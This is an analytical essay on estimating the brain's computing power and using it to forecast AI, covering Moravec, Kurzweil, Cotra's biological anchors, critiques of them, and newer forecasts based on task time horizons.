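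Some of the paper's figures for a single mind contain errors. It lists 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for Llama-3 405B, but the model has 405 billion parameters, so at two FLOP per parameter and 100 tokens per second it needs 8 × 10<sup>13</sup>. The figure for a mouse brain is 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s in the text but 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> in the table. Neither error affects the main results, which use the human brain and the small Llama model.

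The share of computing that goes to digital minds is much less certain. Shiller considers shares from 0.001% to 10%, and admits that these limits "aren't particularly principled". Combined with his growth scenarios and the two main estimates of the computing a mind needs, this range gives from 780 minds to 76 billion in 2030.

He concludes that computing power is unlikely to be what limits the number of digital minds. He separately estimates demand in 2030, with a median of 4.8 million. Running that many at once, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each, would take 0.8% of the moderate scenario's computing power, which is above the 0.001% to 0.1% he finds most plausible. But he expects a digital mind such as a virtual friend to be active for only six hours a week. If that were typical and use were spread evenly, 0.03% would be enough. His conclusion is reasonable for companions but less so for digital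 workers that run continuously.

The calculation leaves out memory. Rubin has 72 gigabytes for every 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic. At that ratio, the chips sold through 2025 would have about 1.4 million terabytes. That is enough to store the synapses of about 14,000 brains at 100 terabytes each, whereas the chips have enough FLOP/s for 20 million brains. The memory shortage disappears if digital minds resemble language models, because thousands of conversations can share one set of parameters, but it is then unclear whether to count one mind or thousands. Shiller counts what users would see as separate individuals, so a single model that plays a hundred virtual friends counts as a hundred.

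## What does a brain-sized budget say about training and about dates?

Shiller estimates how many digital minds the world's chips could run once one has been trained, but leaves out the computing power needed to train it. The first brain-based forecasts of AI also left out training. Moravec and Kurzweil estimated when an affordable computer would be as fast as a brain, and expected machines with human abilities to follow.

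### Dates from affordable hardware

Moravec expected home computers to reach 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, his estimate of the speed needed to match a brain, before 2030. The supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of that speed. But he saw no reason to spend $20 million to imitate one person when there were millions of "inexpensive original-model humans". He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

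In 1990, $1,000 bought a million instructions per second, and reaching 10<sup>14</sup> for the same price takes about 26.6 doublings. Computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, $1,000 would buy 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second in 2043, 2030 or 2017. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by 3.3 doublings, or five years at the middle rate, so the date depends more on the assumed pace of progress than on the biology.

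Home computers reached the speed Moravec predicted roughly on time, but not the memory. NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in 2025 for $1,999 (about $1,000 in 1998 money) and performs about 10<sup>14</sup> 32-bit operations per second. It has 32 gigabytes of memory, about a three-thousandth of the 100 terabytes Moravec expected a brain-sized machine to have.

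In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made the bolder prediction that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by about 2019, at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. A $1,000 graphics card from around 2019 performed about 10<sup>13</sup>, more than a thousand times fewer. Even by the lower estimate he gave in 2005, the card was roughly ten to a hundred times too slow.

The dates they forecast for AI itself have not yet arrived. Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge who questions a person and a machine by text can't tell which is which. Moravec pictured human skills as a landscape under a slow flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998 he thought the water would cover the peaks "within another half century",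 or by about 2048. Progress on the peak skills has been uneven, since computers now hold fluent conversations but no robot has an ordinary person's dexterity.

Both men tied AI too closely to cheap hardware. Companies didn't wait for hardware to become cheap. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre at $35 billion. A company can recover that much because a single model serves a great many people at once, which Moravec left out when he compared one machine with one person.

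He foresaw that training would need more powerful computers than running a robot. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would work through large training sets and copy the results into every robot. But he didn't estimate the total computing this training would take.

### What it took to train a brain

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, attempted that estimate in 2020. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the report's main graphics without the context. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says the report became the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s.

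Cotra set out to estimate the year in which a project could afford the computing to train a "transformative model". Epoch AI explains in its guide to her report that running many copies of such a model would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She treated the brain as proof that some amount of computing can produce general intelligence, then estimated how much computing had "trained" it. The answer depends on what counts as training, so she used six hypotheses, called biological anchors, and gave each a weight.

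| Anchor | Assumption | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Machines learn about as efficiently as a growing child | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Each data point takes 1 second to 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
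| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

#### A human lifetime

At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the brain of a person who reaches 32, or about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, has performed

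$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Cotra's figure is much higher, at about 10<sup>27</sup> before adjustment and 10<sup>28</sup> after, according to Epoch AI. To reach 10<sup>27</sup> in 32 years, a brain would have to run a thousand times faster than Carlsmith's estimate, so the figure presumably includes an allowance for inefficient machines. Epoch AI notes that what people build is usually worse than what nature builds. Cotra also had evidence from AI that the unadjusted figure was too low. It implied a substantial chance that a model trained with as much computing as AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, would already be transformative, and AlphaStar plainly wasn't.

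#### A network with the brain's speed

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They assume a model that does as much computing per "subjective second" as a brain does per second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process what a person processes in one second, which for text is three or four words. The training compute is then

$$C = F \times H \times D,$$

where *F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *D* is the number of data points and *H* is the number of subjective seconds that each data point takes. Cotra based *D* on machine-learning theory and on experiments with networks of different sizes. Bigger networks need more data, so a higher estimate for the brain raises both *F* and *D*.

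*H*, the effective horizon length, is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model's prediction of the next word in a text can be checked immediately, but if the model had to run a company, the results might take years. Cotra considered *H* the largest uncertainty in the forecast, which is why this anchor comes in three versions.

Suppose *F* is 10<sup>15</sup>. Even the short-horizon figure of 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP then pays for 10<sup>17</sup> subjective seconds, or about three billion years of experience.

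#### Genome and evolution

The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, somewhat under a billion. The model therefore needs fewer data points, but each one takes years, because natural selection acts on a genome only through the life of an animal. If a data point takes three years, or 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, then 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP is enough for 10<sup>10</sup> data points, about 13 for every parameter.

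For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed about 10<sup>21</sup> animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. Over a billion years, or 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, the total matches her median if each worm performs about 3,000 FLOP/s:

$$10^{21} \times (3 \times 10^{3}) \times (3 \times 10^{16}) \approx 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

For a worm with 302 neurons, this is about 10 FLOP/s per neuron, while Carlsmith's central estimate is roughly 10,000 for each human neuron. At the human rate, the total would be about 10<sup>44</sup>. Astral Codex Ten gives 10<sup>45</sup> for this anchor, so the sources differ by four orders of magnitude on Cotra's own figure.

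### From a budget to a date

Cotra expected a rapid rise in the size of training runs until 2025. After that she assumed three slower trends:

- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Better algorithms halve the computing required every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

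If algorithms take 2.5 years, the three together multiply what a developer can do by

$$2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2} \times 2^{1/2.5} \approx 2.5\ \text{per year},$$

and each factor of ten takes about two and a half years. Suppose, for illustration, that a company could afford 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025. The medium-horizon anchor is eight factors of ten away, so the company would get there in about 2045.

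Cotra gave each anchor a spread of possible values around its median. For each year, her model works out how much of each spread the affordable compute covers, and adds up the results by weight:

$$P(\text{year}) = \sum_i w_i \times P\big(C_i \le A_i(\text{year})\big)$$

Here *C<sub>i</sub>* is the compute that anchor *i* requires, *A<sub>i</sub>* is what a developer can afford after allowing for better algorithms, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the weight. The probability is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because regulation or other obstacles could get in the way, and too low for late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

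In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040, with a 15% probability by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that short-horizon training would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress in the field. None of these concerns the speed of the brain. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a term for AI that speeds up its own development, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

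### Do brains and machines use computing alike?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that the computing a task takes depends on the method, and that brains and machines use computing so differently that the amount one needs doesn't constrain the amount the other needs. Engineers don't have to search as blindly as evolution did, so they might find a method that makes the old calculation irrelevant, and nobody can predict the date of such a discovery from a price trend. An engineer with unlimited money could have built an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900.

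Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

Cotra's defenders answered that Yudkowsky was attacking a stronger claim than hers. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* describes her framework as a tool for informing a forecast, to be combined with other considerations. Epoch AI's guide offers the more useful answer that training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI. The date when such training becomes affordable is therefore a kind of soft upper bound on when AI will arrive, since a cleverer method would only make it arrive sooner. There is no such bound if no amount of computing would produce the missing abilities with 2020 methods, and Cotra gave only a 10% probability to requirements beyond her anchors.

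In a review posted under Cotra's announcement, a reader defends the framework differently, arguing that it assumes very little. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can enter a higher requirement and a slower rate of improvement. That is true, but it also means the date comes largely from what the user enters. Cotra's medians run from 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup>, and this spread of thirteen orders of magnitude supports a good part of Yudkowsky's complaint.

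The blogger Nostalgebraist thought Cotra's forecast was mostly an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since any requirement becomes affordable if prices fall for long enough. He also pointed out that her estimate of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, and that she said she had spent the least time on that estimate.

So far, no discovery has made compute irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten finds only two bends in the trends, one around 2010, when training runs began to grow faster, and one around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computing to reason before answering. By this account, Yudkowsky was closer about the date, but his reason hasn't come true. Someone who considers reasoning models a new method would judge him more favorably.

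### How much text does a learner need?

People learn to speak and reason from far fewer words than language models do. A person who took in three and a half words a second from birth to age 32, without ever sleeping, would get through 3.5 billion words. At a more realistic two hours a day, the total by age 20 would be about 180 million. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or some 12 trillion words. That is over 3,000 times the first total and about 65,000 times the second.

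The brain, however, does more computing per word. Llama's training took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> per word. A brain at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s performs 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP in the time it takes to read a word. Llama's training covered about 3,400 times as many words as the sleepless reader, with a ninetieth of the computing for each, so it used 38 times the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of a human lifetime.

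This is a serious problem for the lifetime anchor, which is based on the assumption that machines learn about as efficiently as children. Children learn from sight as well as words, but the amount they see can't be the main reason they need so few words, because people who are blind from birth still learn to talk and reason. This is true even though the eye may supply far more data than text does. If it sends a million signals ten times a second, as Moravec assumed, it delivers 10<sup>16</sup> signals in 32 years, about 600 times the number of Llama's tokens.

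A better reply is that evolution did part of the learning in advance. The genome, at under a gigabyte, is too small to hold much knowledge, but it could well specify a very good way of learning. In that case, the lifetime anchor leaves out the computation needed to find that way of learning, while the evolution anchor includes the computation done by every animal with a nervous system in the meantime. Engineers might find an equally good way of learning with much less computation than evolution needed, but nobody knows how much less.

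### The lifetime budget, already spent

Published estimates suggest that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The table divides the training compute of these and some earlier models by the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, using the low, central and high estimates for the brain.

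| Model | Training FLOP | Lifetimes at 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10<sup>15</sup> | Lifetimes at 10<sup>17</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 250 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,800 | 38 | 0.38 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |

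Google's PaLM passed the central figure in 2022, and Grok 4 has since passed the highest. Training runs of this size are no longer remarkable. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

These runs show that a lifetime's worth of computing, used as engineers now use it, is not enough for human-level AI. GPT-4 used 20 lifetimes' worth and could not do many things that an ordinary adult can. The runs don't show that the brain needs more than 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, or that no machine could learn what a person learns from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They also don't exceed the lifetime anchor as Cotra used it, because Grok 4's total is a twentieth of her adjusted median. But that comparison understates the evidence against the anchor, because her figures assume 2020 methods, which have since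 improved a great deal.

### Which inputs missed

John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's version of the model compares its inputs with measurements by Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten applies the results to Cotra's forecast as well. Both forecasters came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but they ignored that training runs would get longer. Their large mistake was to put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when Epoch AI measured it at 200%, a tripling. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also reports that new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year.

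An error in the assumed growth rate compounds quickly. Over five years, computing becomes 3.7 times as effective if it improves by 30% a year, but 243 times as effective if it triples every year.

Cotra's main source had measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 researchers needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, partly because the AlexNet researchers could aim directly at a simple, well-defined test and partly because a transformative model might need advances on several separate problems. Later research found that the rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy and left few savings to find, while the most advanced models had more room for improvement. Her adjustment made the error worse but did not cause it, since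 halving every 16 months would still have given only a 13-fold gain in five years.

Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute, which counts both added computing and better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, while the forecasters had expected 3.6-fold. It also gives 3.6-fold as the measured growth in computing alone, so one of the two 3.6 figures may be a mistake. Cotra's trends for the years after 2025 multiply to only 2.5-fold a year. When Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers, the median date moved to 2030.

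A rough calculation with Cotra's anchors gives much the same answer. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was equivalent to about 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2020. That is above her median for the lifetime anchor and about 800 times below her median for the short-horizon anchor. If this effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, training runs would reach the short-horizon median in 2028, the medium-horizon median in late 2030 and the long-horizon median in 2033. At that rate, a thousandfold difference in the requirement changes the date by less than three years, so the choice of anchor matters little. The calculation ignores Cotra's limits on spending and algorithmic progress, and companies may not be able to sustain such growth.

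Astral Codex Ten treats the short-horizon anchor as ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and a growing share of those that take hours. This seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. Cotra's horizon is how much experience it takes during training to judge whether a change to the model helped, while the length of a task describes what the finished model can do. Developers trained these models largely to predict the next word, which has about the shortest possible horizon, yet the models can complete tasks that take hours. That is some evidence for short-horizon training, as Cotra suspected in 2022, though developers have since added training on longer tasks.

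The model's forecast was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, had criticised the model for treating algorithmic progress and the fall in prices as single numbers when both were uncertain. If Cotra had given each a range of values, as she did for the anchors, the model would have put more weight on early dates, and the importance of algorithmic progress would have been easier to see.

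### Task lengths in place of brains

Cotra now works at METR, a research group that tests AI agents, and her recent forecasts start from its measurements. METR gives an agent software tasks and records how long a skilled person would need for each. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time.

These forecasts have also turned out too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. The following month, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully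 automate AI research and development during 2026.

In the same article she doubts that many tasks are really a year long. People can usually split a project of several months into pieces of a few weeks, so an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on much larger ones. She doesn't expect this to work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well may itself take two months. To the extent that it works, there is less reason to think that a transformative model must learn from data points that each last years, as the long-horizon anchor assumes.

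Other forecasters use the same measurements. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that time horizons double every 170 days and calculates that agents will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. At that point, its author expects automation to start speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's model still calculates how much effective compute such an AI requires, as Cotra's did for a transformative model, but it bases the requirement on time horizons. Its later version also uses estimates of how much AI speeds up research.
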